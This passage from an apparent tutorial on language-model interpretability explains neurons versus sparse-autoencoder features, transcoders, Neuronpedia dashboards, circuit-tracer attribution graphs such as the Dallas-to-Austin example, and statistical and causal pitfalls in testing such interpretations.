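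For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. Korznikov and colleagues ranked neurons by their causal effect on this probability and searched for a small set that could reproduce it. Eleven neurons were enough to reproduce 95 per cent of it. Some respond to words in the prompt, one responds to hunger, and others promote "eat". Reversing the hunger neuron and making it five times as strong sharply lowered the probability of "eat" and raised those of unrelated verbs such as "spin". When the researchers zeroed only the 11 neurons, "eat" kept about a fifth of its probability, so the drawing leaves out part of the mechanism. On 15 other prompts, the median circuit had 12 neurons, and one prompt needed more than 50. The search also keeps whichever neurons produce the right answer when the others are set to zero, so Drori's objection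 could apply here too.

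## Looking up neurons and features, and graphing how features interact

Training a model to have few connections or few active neurons makes its graphs smaller, but doesn't help someone inspecting a model that already exists. The usual alternative is to leave that model unchanged and train a second one to rewrite the first model's activations as a short list of active features. Websites then store examples of when each feature is active, and programs link the features into graphs.

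### Why many tools moved from neurons to features

Polysemantic neurons respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example, in an image network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, give the usual explanation that a model has to represent many more concepts than it has neurons. They add that neurons' activations are often not zero, which makes it hard to tell when a neuron is really active.

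Superposition means storing more concepts than there are neurons. For example, two neurons can store three concepts if each concept has its own direction, such as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron responds to all three concepts, but the two neurons' values together identify the concept as long as only one is present at a time. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If two neurons store only two concepts, along (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7), each neuron responds to both concepts.

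Early attempts to describe neurons went badly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Cammarata recalls two results from 2023. Anthropic scored the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron got 0. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Shone and Dunlap (2026) write in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that researchers also gave up on neurons because representations seemed to change from layer to layer and facts seemed to be spread over many neurons.

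### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse dictionary is a small network with one inner layer. From an activation vector *h* it computes

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each coordinate of *z* is the activation of one feature. The function *f* removes negative values, and in some versions keeps only the *k* largest. Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is the vector that one feature adds to the output. The dictionary has many more features than *h* has coordinates, often at least 32 times as many. A factor of 32 would give GPT-2 small 24,576 features per layer.

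What the dictionary has to output depends on its type:

| Type | Input | Output to match |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | Activations at one place | The same activations |
| Per-layer transcoder | Input of a feed-forward block | Output of that block |
| Cross-layer transcoder | Input of a feed-forward block | A share of the output of that block and every later one |

An SAE breaks down what a vector contains, while a transcoder approximates a step of the computation. A transcoder can therefore replace a feed-forward block, which makes it more useful than an SAE for tracing causes.

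Take a dictionary with three features whose output vectors are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). It can describe the vector (3, 4) as 3A + 4B or as 5C. Training favours 5C because it rewards the dictionary for having few active features. A common training objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert y - \hat y\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

where *y* is the vector to match and λ sets the penalty on activity. The choice of λ determines how much detail the dictionary leaves out. Here are two descriptions of (3, 5):

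| Description | Squared error | Sum of activations | Loss with λ = 0.5 | Loss with λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5C | 1 | 5 | 3.5 | 11 |
| 5C + 1B | 0 | 6 | 3 | 12 |

The exact description has the lower loss under the weaker penalty, but under the stronger one, dropping B gives a lower loss and leaves an error of (0, 1), even though B may matter to the model.

These errors can make a model's predictions much worse. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a model's residual stream usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Papers had made the damage look small by reporting the share of "loss recovered". If deleting a layer's activations raises the prediction error from 3 to 10, and replacing them with the SAE's version raises it to 3.35,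 the SAE has recovered 95 per cent of the loss, but that increase of 0.35 is large for a language model. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, broadly agreed but replied that such losses are hard to convert into computing power, and guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway.

Arora and colleagues list two other faults of learned features. A larger dictionary may split one concept into several narrower features. It may also "absorb" a concept. For example, a feature for words beginning with S may be inactive on "snake" because a snake feature already covers it. A user who relied on the S feature's label would wrongly conclude that the model hadn't represented the first letter.

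### How to read a Neuronpedia dashboard

Neuronpedia has a page, called a dashboard, for each feature. To build one, a program runs many texts through the model and the dictionary and records the feature's activations. The page has five main parts:

| Part | What it contains | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Top activations | Texts in which the feature is most active, with the tokens highlighted | Weaker activations may follow a different pattern |
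| Top logits | Tokens that the feature's output vector raises or lowers most | Covers only the direct effect on the output |
| Activation density | The share of tokens on which the feature is active | Depends on the texts used |
| Explanation | A short description written by a language model | May be too broad, too narrow or wrong |
| Live test | The feature's activations on text that the user types in | Shows activity, not whether the activity matters |

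A dashboard also shows where its descriptions and examples come from, which affects how to interpret them. For one feature at layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, Neuronpedia has the description "release of versions and dates", written by a small Gemini model. The examples come from 10,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, or 1.28 million tokens in total, taken from a collection of chatbot conversations. A feature active on one token in 10,000 would have about 128 examples, while one active on one token in a million would probably have one or two, or none. A feature for legal contracts might look rare only because people seldom paste contracts into a chatbot.

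Descriptions of the same feature can differ. Neuronpedia shows two for a feature at layer 11 of GPT-2 small. The one by GPT-3.5 is about phrases that start with "a" followed by something positive, and the one by GPT-4o mini is about the article "a" in various contexts. If GPT-3.5 is right, the feature should be much less active on "a disaster" than on "a delight", and a user can check this by typing in both phrases. The dashboard for a feature in the small model Pythia-70M is marked "No Scores", meaning no one has measured how well the description predicts the feature's activity.

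*Announcing Neuronpedia*, an early introduction to the site, warns that the strongest examples can be misleading and calls testing on new text crucial for checking one's understanding. Two features may look alike on their dashboards but have different effects. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes pairs of features that are active on the same prompt but connect to entirely different later features, so that only one affects the answer. Its researchers ranked each feature's connections to later features by weight, adjusted for how often the features are active together. Giving a language model a list of the top connections made it modestly better at predicting which feature would change the output.

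### Ordinary neurons return

Neuronpedia started in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small and later focused on learned features. By autumn 2026, it offered over five terabytes of data and a search over more than 50 million features and other vectors, for models up to Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

In October and November 2026, interpretability researchers debated whether they had abandoned neurons too early. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that they had misread the evidence for superposition. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with related offshoots, and about 7 per cent have two related jobs. He compares a neuron's growth during training to a branch sprouting twigs.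 One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think these inputs were unrelated. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations he includes.

His colleagues provided more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its feed-forward neurons for each token. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in the chosen experts raised the prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and another model used these to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly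 easy, because random text seldom shares a topic with the passage. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values back into the model repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

Shone and Dunlap, working at Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John". Its automatic description, which covers only what activates it, doesn't mention the name. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. A neuron could still add different concepts on different occasions, so this doesn't show that each neuron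 has one meaning. *NeuronScope* (2026) assumes that many neurons have several meanings. It sorts a neuron's activations into groups before describing them, and these descriptions matched the activations significantly better than single-pass ones did.

Neurons also have practical advantages. They are the model's own parts, so they need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons could be as small and as accurate as circuits made of SAE features, as long as the neurons were ranked with a good method. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, that neurons worked about as well as trained methods for changing a model's behaviour. Neurons were better than keyword search at detecting harmful text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

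Neurons may be easier to describe than researchers thought in 2023, but a complete graph of one prediction still contains far too many of them to draw. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated Goodfire's removal test on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9 per cent rise in error. The share of neurons that a model needed per token fell with size, from 37.9 per cent in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the largest has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many. Both shares are well above the 7.8 per cent that Goodfire kept in its one model.

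### Finding directions without training a dictionary

ICA Lens is a toolkit for finding directions more cheaply than by training a dictionary. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, use independent component analysis (ICA), an established statistical method. It relies on the fact that a meaningful direction tends to be selective: close to zero on most tokens and large on a few. The values along a random direction look more like a bell curve. Kurtosis measures the difference:

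$$\mathrm{kurtosis} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(x-\mu)^4\right]}{\sigma^4}$$

where μ is the average and σ the standard deviation. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. A direction with a value of 0 on 99 tokens and 10 on one has a kurtosis of about 98.

The program scales all activation vectors to the same length, subtracts the average, and rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance. It then searches for a set of directions along which the distribution of values is as far from a bell curve as possible. There can be no more directions than coordinates, so GPT-2 small has at most 768 per layer, compared with tens of thousands of features in a typical SAE. The positive and negative ends of each direction need separate labels.

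In a sentence about money, the SAE features that Liu and Han chose mostly peaked at one token or a short phrase, while ICA scores changed more smoothly across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". Some ICA directions closely matched an SAE feature, such as one that marks repetition in GPT-2 small (cosine similarity 0.75). Many others had only weak matches, so the two methods find partly different things.

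A few ICA directions worked about as well as a few features from public SAEs as inputs to simple classifiers. Removing a handful of directions also changed the intended classification with little effect on others. Removing 500 had larger side effects because that is a large share of the small ICA set. Liu and Han recommend ICA as a first step before a resource-intensive dictionary, not as a replacement for one. Their online explorer covers GPT-2 small and two models with 2 billion parameters. To check a label, annotators write sentences that should activate the direction and similar ones that should not.

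### Building an attribution graph

A dashboard covers one feature in many texts, while an attribution graph covers many features in one text. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the version based on transcoders in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), and Hanna and colleagues describe the steps:

1. Train a transcoder for every feed-forward block, or download a set, and use the transcoders in place of the blocks.
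2. Run the model on the prompt and record which features are active at each position.
3. Freeze every attention weight, and the number by which each normalisation step divides, at their values for this prompt.
4. Compute the direct effect of every active feature and input token on every later feature and on the logits of the likeliest next tokens.
5. Add an error node for each block and position, to hold the difference between the block's real output and the transcoder's version.
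6. Prune nodes and edges with little influence on the output.
7. Read the dashboards of the remaining features and group those with similar roles into "supernodes".
8. Change the features in a group and see whether the model's output changes as the graph suggests.

Freezing makes the fourth step exact. Normally a change in one feature can alter where heads attend and how much a normalisation step shrinks the vector, so effects don't simply add up. With these parts fixed, everything between two features is multiplication and addition. The direct effect of a source *s* on a target *t* is

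$$\mathrm{effect}(s \to t) = a_s\,(P\,d_s)\cdot e_t$$

where *a<sub>s</sub>* is the source's activation, *d<sub>s</sub>* is the vector it adds, and *e<sub>t</sub>* is the direction that the target responds to. The matrix *P* stands for the frozen route between them. If the source is at another position and the only link is a head with an attention weight of 0.5, for instance, *P* includes a factor of 0.5.

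Suppose a "Texas" feature responds to the direction (0.5, 1), and three sources reach it:

| Source | Activation | Vector on arrival, per unit | Product with (0.5, 1) | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" feature | 4 | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 4 |
| "State" feature | 2 | (−1, 1) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Error node | 1 | (−1, 0) | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The effects add up to 4.5, which is exactly the "Texas" feature's value before its activation function, apart from constants. Without the error node, the total would be 5 and the graph would not match the model. Nobody can look up what the error node means, because it is whatever the transcoder missed.

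Pruning ranks nodes by their influence on the output, both direct and through other nodes, and keeps the highest-ranked ones until their combined influence reaches a set share of the total. If five nodes have 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of the influence, a threshold of 0.8 keeps the first three, which make up 85 per cent.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The standard example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a model should complete with "Austin". Hanna and colleagues traced this prompt through Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, using cross-layer transcoders with 2.5 million features. They found features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin", which suggests that the model works out the state first and then its capital. In a matching prompt about Oakland, features for California played the same role.

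To test this, they multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original value. They made these changes at layers 16 to 21:

| Rank | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Austin (0.441) | Sacramento (0.303) |
| 2 | not (0.077) | San (0.112) |
| 3 | the (0.053) | Austin (0.087) |

The answer changed from Texas's capital to California's, as expected from the graph. But the changes to the features were far outside the normal range, so the result shows that these features can determine the state, but not how much the original answer depended on them.

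Users can run the same kind of test in the browser with Neuronpedia's version of the graph. In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, Lin (2025) reports the results of suppressing one step at a time. The model answered "Texas" when the "capital" group was suppressed, and "Albany", the capital of New York, when the "Texas" group was suppressed. Each time, the model lost only the suppressed step, which is hard to explain if it had memorised a link from Dallas to Austin. Lin calls the results strong evidence but not proof. Arora and colleagues later found similar groups among the ordinary neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, so the steps are probably not just a product of the transcoders.

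In another example, Gemma was given the start of a Spanish sentence about the sport that Michael Jordan plays, and continued it with "baloncesto en la NBA". Its graph contained separate groups of features for basketball and for Spanish. When Hanna and colleagues set the Spanish features to −2 times their original values throughout, the model continued with "basket for the Boston Celtics". This was in English and still about basketball, though it named the wrong team for Jordan.

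### The circuit-tracer library

Two Anthropic Fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, wrote the open-source library circuit-tracer, which Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced in May of that year. It finds, draws and tests attribution graphs but doesn't train transcoders, so a user needs a model for which someone has already published a set. The 2025 paper covers models with up to 14 billion parameters, against 2 billion for earlier open-source tools. By version 0.5.0, PyPI's *circuit-tracer* listed transcoders for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters and for OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. (A separate copy of the project publishes this package, so its settings may differ from those of the original.)

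Gemma 2 2B runs on a free Google Colab machine with 15 GB of graphics memory, and larger models need up to 40 GB. Neuronpedia needs no installation, but it restricts the choice of model and limited prompts to 64 tokens when it added Qwen3 4B in August 2025. Long prompts are a problem in general because they activate more features. The package considers at most 7,500 features by default, which allows tens of millions of possible edges.

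The default settings on PyPI keep the nodes that together account for 80 per cent of the influence and the edges that account for 98 per cent. Hanna and colleagues use 80 and 95 per cent in their example. Someone comparing two graphs should check these numbers first, since a feature may be missing from one graph only because its threshold was stricter. By default, the library traces the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if those cover 95 per cent of the probability. It can also trace the difference between two logits, which is useful for studying why the model ranked "Austin" above "Texas", for example.

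Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the total influence on the output that starts at input tokens rather than error nodes. Suppose an output gets 70 per cent of its input from a feature and 30 per cent from an error node, and the feature gets 60 per cent from the prompt and 40 per cent from another error node. The replacement score is then 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The completeness score is less strict. It is the average share of each node's direct input that does not come from error nodes, with more weight given to influential nodes. In the example, those shares are 70 per cent for the output and 60 per cent for the feature. Neither score measures whether the labels are right, and both vary with the prompt and the transcoders, so a good score for the Dallas graph doesn't mean the next graph will score well.

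### Adding attention to the graph

In the Dallas graph, an edge can carry information from the word "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but because attention is frozen, the graph doesn't show why a head attended to "Dallas". Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that transcoder graphs often miss the features responsible for attention.

The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University addressed this by replacing the attention layers as well. Their replacement, Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), breaks each attention layer into many small units, only a few of which are active at once. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, and Lin and colleagues announced them in April 2026. The label "16k-k64" on one Lorsa set probably means that a layer has about 16,000 features, with 64 active at a time.

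Attention features appear as triangles and transcoder features as circles. Clicking on a triangle opens a dashboard where the user can point at a token to see which positions the feature drew on. Another panel lists the features that produced the attention score, both individually and in pairs with one feature at each position. The pairs resemble those in HeadVis, but here they explain a node in a graph that leads to the model's answer. Using attention features adds a second approximation. Lorsa may spread one head's work over several features or combine several heads in one feature, so a triangle doesn't correspond to a head that the user could look up in HeadVis.

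### Objections to attribution graphs

An attribution graph describes a replacement model, which can give the right output by a different method from the original. For example, if a block adds two numbers, a transcoder could learn one feature for "2 and 4" that outputs 6, another for "3 and 5" that outputs 8, and so on. It would reproduce the block perfectly on familiar sums, but its graph would show a lookup table even though the model does arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues reported that their best replacement model, without error corrections, chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. They respond that error nodes and frozen attention make the graph's totals match the original model exactly on the prompt being studied, and that interventions test the explanation in the original model. A lookup table could also produce matching totals, so the interventions are the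 main evidence that a graph shows the method the original model uses.

Error nodes also restore the totals without explaining them. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that a graph may miss important mechanisms when much of the influence comes from error nodes. A user can recognise such a graph by its low scores but needs better transcoders to repair it.

Grouping by hand gives the person who draws the graph a lot of freedom. In the published Dallas graph, the "Texas" node combines six features, each from a different layer between 4 and 20. Someone who expected a "Texas" step could easily group every feature related to Texas, including some with different effects on the answer. The program by Arora and colleagues removes some of this freedom by grouping nodes according to their measured inputs and effects. They also object to the method as a whole, because Ameisen and colleagues compared their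 transcoders with neurons chosen by how active they were, not with neurons ranked by the same gradient-based method as the features. The comparison may therefore have made trained features look more necessary than they are.

Many prompts don't give a clear graph. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They reported that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these successes captured only a small part of the model's mechanisms. Published graphs come mostly from that quarter, so a newcomer whose first graph is full of vague features and error nodes has probably done nothing wrong. Each graph also explains only one prompt, and Hanna and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to combine several into an account of how a model does a task.

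## Testing what a display suggests

A dashboard, an attention picture or an attribution graph can suggest a claim about a model, such as "this neuron responds to legal contracts". Testing the claim means first deciding what result would show it to be wrong. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) cites an argument that many such pictures help researchers build intuitions but don't make claims that anyone could disprove. A display can be turned into a testable claim in five steps:

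1. Write down a prediction with a numerical pass mark. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) recommends setting the mark before the analysis, so that nobody can quietly replace a failed claim with a weaker one.
2. Try the prediction on texts that played no part in forming it, preferably from several sources.
3. Include texts on which the unit should stay inactive, especially near misses. Writing new sentences, as the HeadVis researchers did, is a good way to get them.
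4. Run the same analysis on a random direction, or on the same network with random weights, to see whether it finds a similar pattern there.
5. Ablate or patch the unit, measure the change in the model's output, and compare it with the effect of doing the same to randomly chosen units.

### An example with numbers

Suppose an engineer browsing a neuron's dashboard picks out 20 sentences from contracts, and the neuron is active on 18 of them. The engineer predicts that the neuron will be active on at least 70 of 100 new contract sentences and at most 10 of 100 news sentences.

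| Sentences | Number tested | Neuron active |
|---|---|---|
| From contracts, picked on the dashboard | 20 | 18 |
| From contracts, fresh | 100 | 30 |
| From news reports, fresh | 100 | 5 |
| With "shall", from hymns and old novels | 100 | 84 |

The prediction fails. The neuron was active on 30 of 100 sentences, so the true rate is probably between 21 and 40 per cent, and luck can't explain the 90 per cent in the first row. The first 20 sentences came from a page that lists texts on which the neuron is active, so they were bound to make the label look accurate.

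The neuron has some connection with contracts, since it is active on 30 per cent of contract sentences and 5 per cent of news sentences, but the label is still poor. If 1 per cent of ordinary sentences come from contracts and the rest behave like news, a sample of 10,000 will contain 100 contract sentences and 9,900 others. The neuron will be active on 30 of the contract sentences and 495 of the others. Only 30 of the 525 sentences that activate it, about 6 per cent, will come from contracts.

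The engineer then notices that 27 of the 30 active contract sentences contain "shall", compared with 4 of the 70 inactive ones. This is a new hypothesis, so it must be tested on new texts, and the hymns and novels support it.

To test whether the model uses the neuron, the engineer runs the model on 100 new sentences containing "shall" with the neuron fixed at its average activation. The logit of the correct next word falls by 0.30 on average, but this drop means little without a comparison. If doing the same to ten random neurons of similar activity lowers the logit by between 0.02 and 0.35, this neuron's effect is not unusual. If none of the ten lowers it by more than 0.05, the neuron probably matters.

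Even when tests confirm what a unit responds to, the unit may have little influence on the model's answer. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) reports that learned features helped predict whether a model would get multiple-choice questions wrong. Changing selected features shifted the model's preference between answers more than changing random active features did. However, these changes rarely altered the model's final answer, and their effects varied with the prompt format and the order of the options.

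### One neuron, three meanings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) found that a neuron's apparent meaning can depend on the dataset. Its "neurons" are coordinates of the vector that BERT's last layer produces for a whole sentence. The Quora questions that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about what a song meant. In Wikipedia passages, the strongest activations came from sentences that began with a date and described an event, and in novels they came from sentences about people taking things out of bags and pockets.

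Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained the strongest examples or random ones:

| Ten sentences chosen by | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Activation of a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Position along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Chance | 29 | 14% |

Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, so a clear pattern in a neuron's top ten examples is not evidence that the neuron is a natural unit of the model. Across four datasets, neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns each.

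This happens partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, which form clusters. If sentences about songs, mathematics and cooking lie at about 5, 3 and 1 along some direction, the top ten sentences will all be about songs, even if the direction has nothing to do with music. The datasets also occupy different regions of the space, so each has a different cluster furthest along the direction.

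Some patterns did carry over between datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation increased. This held for 27.0 per cent of the neuron-word pairs they tested in the novels, and for 7.4 per cent in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages. They recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets. That advice applies to HeadVis on Neuronpedia, where all the examples come from one text collection.

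### Random networks and false positives

A network with random weights has learned nothing, which makes it a useful control. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder, and the researchers scored how well the descriptions predicted the features' activity. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores were near chance only in a control where each token got a new random vector every time it occurred.

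The descriptions of features in the random networks can be correct. A random network still gives the word "bank" a similar vector each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "bank", and the description "the word bank" will predict its activity well. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In the trained network, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random ones they still responded to only one or a few. A feature that responds to a single word is therefore weak evidence of learning, even if its description scores well. The control separated trained from random networks better in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters, than in the larger ones.

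In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the network unchanged but made part of the autoencoder random, either by fixing some of its weights at random values or by keeping its feature directions close to their random starting points. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for targeted changes to what the model knows, while fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90 and 0.72. The rest of each autoencoder could still adapt to the random part, so the scores don't prove that trained features are meaningless. In a separate test on artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, although they reproduced 71 per cent of the variation in the data.

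False positives also arise from testing many units at once. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. In a standard analysis, parts of its brain appeared to respond to social emotions, because the analysis didn't correct for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the mistake with a randomly initialised BERT, in which some activations correlated significantly with whether film reviews were positive. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, a search through GPT-2 small's 36,864 neurons would produce about 1,843 such results by chance. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests, to about 0.0000014, removes nearly all of them, but also many weak true effects.

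*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes knockoffs, a less strict method that makes a fake copy of each feature and selects only features that predict the labels clearly better than their copies. The method selected 129 features, with the expected share of false ones limited to at most 10 per cent, or about 13 features. Such corrections don't help when an effect is well above chance but just as large in a random network, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends also comparing against random networks.

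### How machine-written descriptions are scored

A second language model usually scores the descriptions on sites like Neuronpedia. There are four common methods, which van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compare:

| Method | What the scoring model does | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Guesses the activation at every token from the description | Correlation between guessed and real activations |
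| Detection | Guesses which texts activate the feature | How well it separates active from inactive texts |
| Fuzzing | Judges whether marked tokens fit the description | How well it separates correct from incorrect marks |
| Purity | Labels texts by whether they contain the concept | Whether the highest activations fall on those texts |

In simulation, guesses of 0, 0, 8, 0 for real activations of 0, 0, 5, 0 have a correlation of 1, because correlation ignores scale. Detection and fuzzing often use balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on active and inactive texts. A scorer that accepts 90 per cent of the active texts and rejects 70 per cent of the inactive ones gets 0.80, while random guessing would give 0.50. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that detection and fuzzing scores together had a correlation of 0.61 with simulation scores and took about a seventeenth of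 the time.

A single score of a feature description is unreliable. In Pythia-160M, the average simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 depending on the text collection, and the average detection score from 0.655 to 0.688. The scores of individual features varied much more. For simulation, the random choice of example texts accounted for 59 per cent of the variance and the type of autoencoder for less than 7 per cent. The ten best features on one random draw had no reliable overlap with the ten best on another. Van der Ben and colleagues found detection the most stable method overall. When they changed only the wording of the descriptions, fuzzing scores changed considerably.

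*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found another problem with fuzzing in the scores that Neuronpedia stores for GPT-2 small. The program that prepares the test marks an average of 3.6 tokens in inactive texts and 1.9 in active ones. A rule that answers "yes" unless a text has the number of marks used for inactive texts reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 without using any description. The language models that had read the descriptions reached 0.838, so a score of 0.838 is not in itself evidence of a good description. The result doesn't show that Neuronpedia ranks features wrongly, because the language models didn't seem to be counting marks.

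Shuffling the descriptions between features is a better check. On texts cut at random points, one scoring model's guesses correlated with the real activations at 0.331 on average when the model was given the right description, and at 0.013 when it was given another feature's. Chen recommends publishing every score next to the best score a rule can reach without the description.

Another way to check a feature's description is to write new texts that fit it and see whether they activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports that this failed for a feature that Neuronpedia described as web development instructions, because none of the texts activated it. Texts written from a narrower description, about the programming language Dart, activated it strongly.

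A low score doesn't show whether the description or the feature is at fault. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that compares descriptions from three language models under three scoring methods and helps a person sort the failures. A description may miss a shared word ending or a shared topic, or the feature's examples may have nothing in common. Agreement between the models is some evidence for a description, but Kim and colleagues point out that the models may share biases.

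### Removing a part can mislead

Ablation can make an important component look useless because another one compensates, as the backup name mover heads do in GPT-2 small. Suppose head A adds 3 to the logit of the right answer, and head B adds nothing while A is present but adds 3 when A is removed. Removing either head alone leaves the logit unchanged, but removing both lowers it by 3. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* points out that a component's importance depends on which others are present. A researcher who suspects this can remove components in pairs or groups, though testing every pair of GPT-2 small's 144 heads takes 10,296 runs per prompt.

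Ablation can also make a neuron seem more informative than it is. Suppose a neuron's activation is close to 5 on every text, and later layers have adjusted to it. Setting the activation to zero may damage the output badly, although the neuron carries almost no information about any particular text. Replacing the activation with its average across texts would change almost nothing, so comparing the two kinds of ablation reveals the error.

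Patching and ablation can also disagree. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that copying in any one of several components may change the answer even though removing any one of them doesn't. Take two heads that help a model choose between "Paris" and "Rome". The last column gives the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome":

| Run | Head A | Head B | Lead of "Paris" |
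|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower prompt | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Colosseum prompt | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Colosseum prompt, A removed | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Colosseum prompt, A copied from the Eiffel Tower run | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The model still answers "Rome" without head A, but it answers "Paris" when A's activation is replaced with the one from the other prompt. Changing head A's activation is therefore enough to change the answer, though the model doesn't need the head to give the original one. Lincroft and colleagues add that a successful patch doesn't show that the information is stored only in the patched place, or that this place matters for other prompts.

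### Activations the model never produces

Patching can create a combination of values that the model never produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all normal activations lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin. They also found that three common methods, including replacing a vector with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, produced activations outside the normal distribution.

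This is harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part. But if the unusual part triggers a route through the network that ordinary text never uses, the model may give the expected answer for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues mention experiments that multiply features by up to 15. The Dallas test on Gemma multiplied features by 10 and carries the same risk.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how well researchers could detect such cases. They added hidden routes that no ordinary test prompt was meant to activate to four language models, and ran more than a million interventions. Some interventions gave the expected answer only because of a hidden route. Measuring the distance from the inserted activation to the nearest normal one didn't identify these interventions. On a task about "he" and "she", this measure scored below chance for every model because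 the misleading activations tended to be closer to normal than the others.

Checking the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen restricted each later neuron's value to its range in normal runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the answer's lead disappeared. This identified most of the misleading cases in which single neurons had unusual values, but often missed cases in which only the combination of values was unusual.

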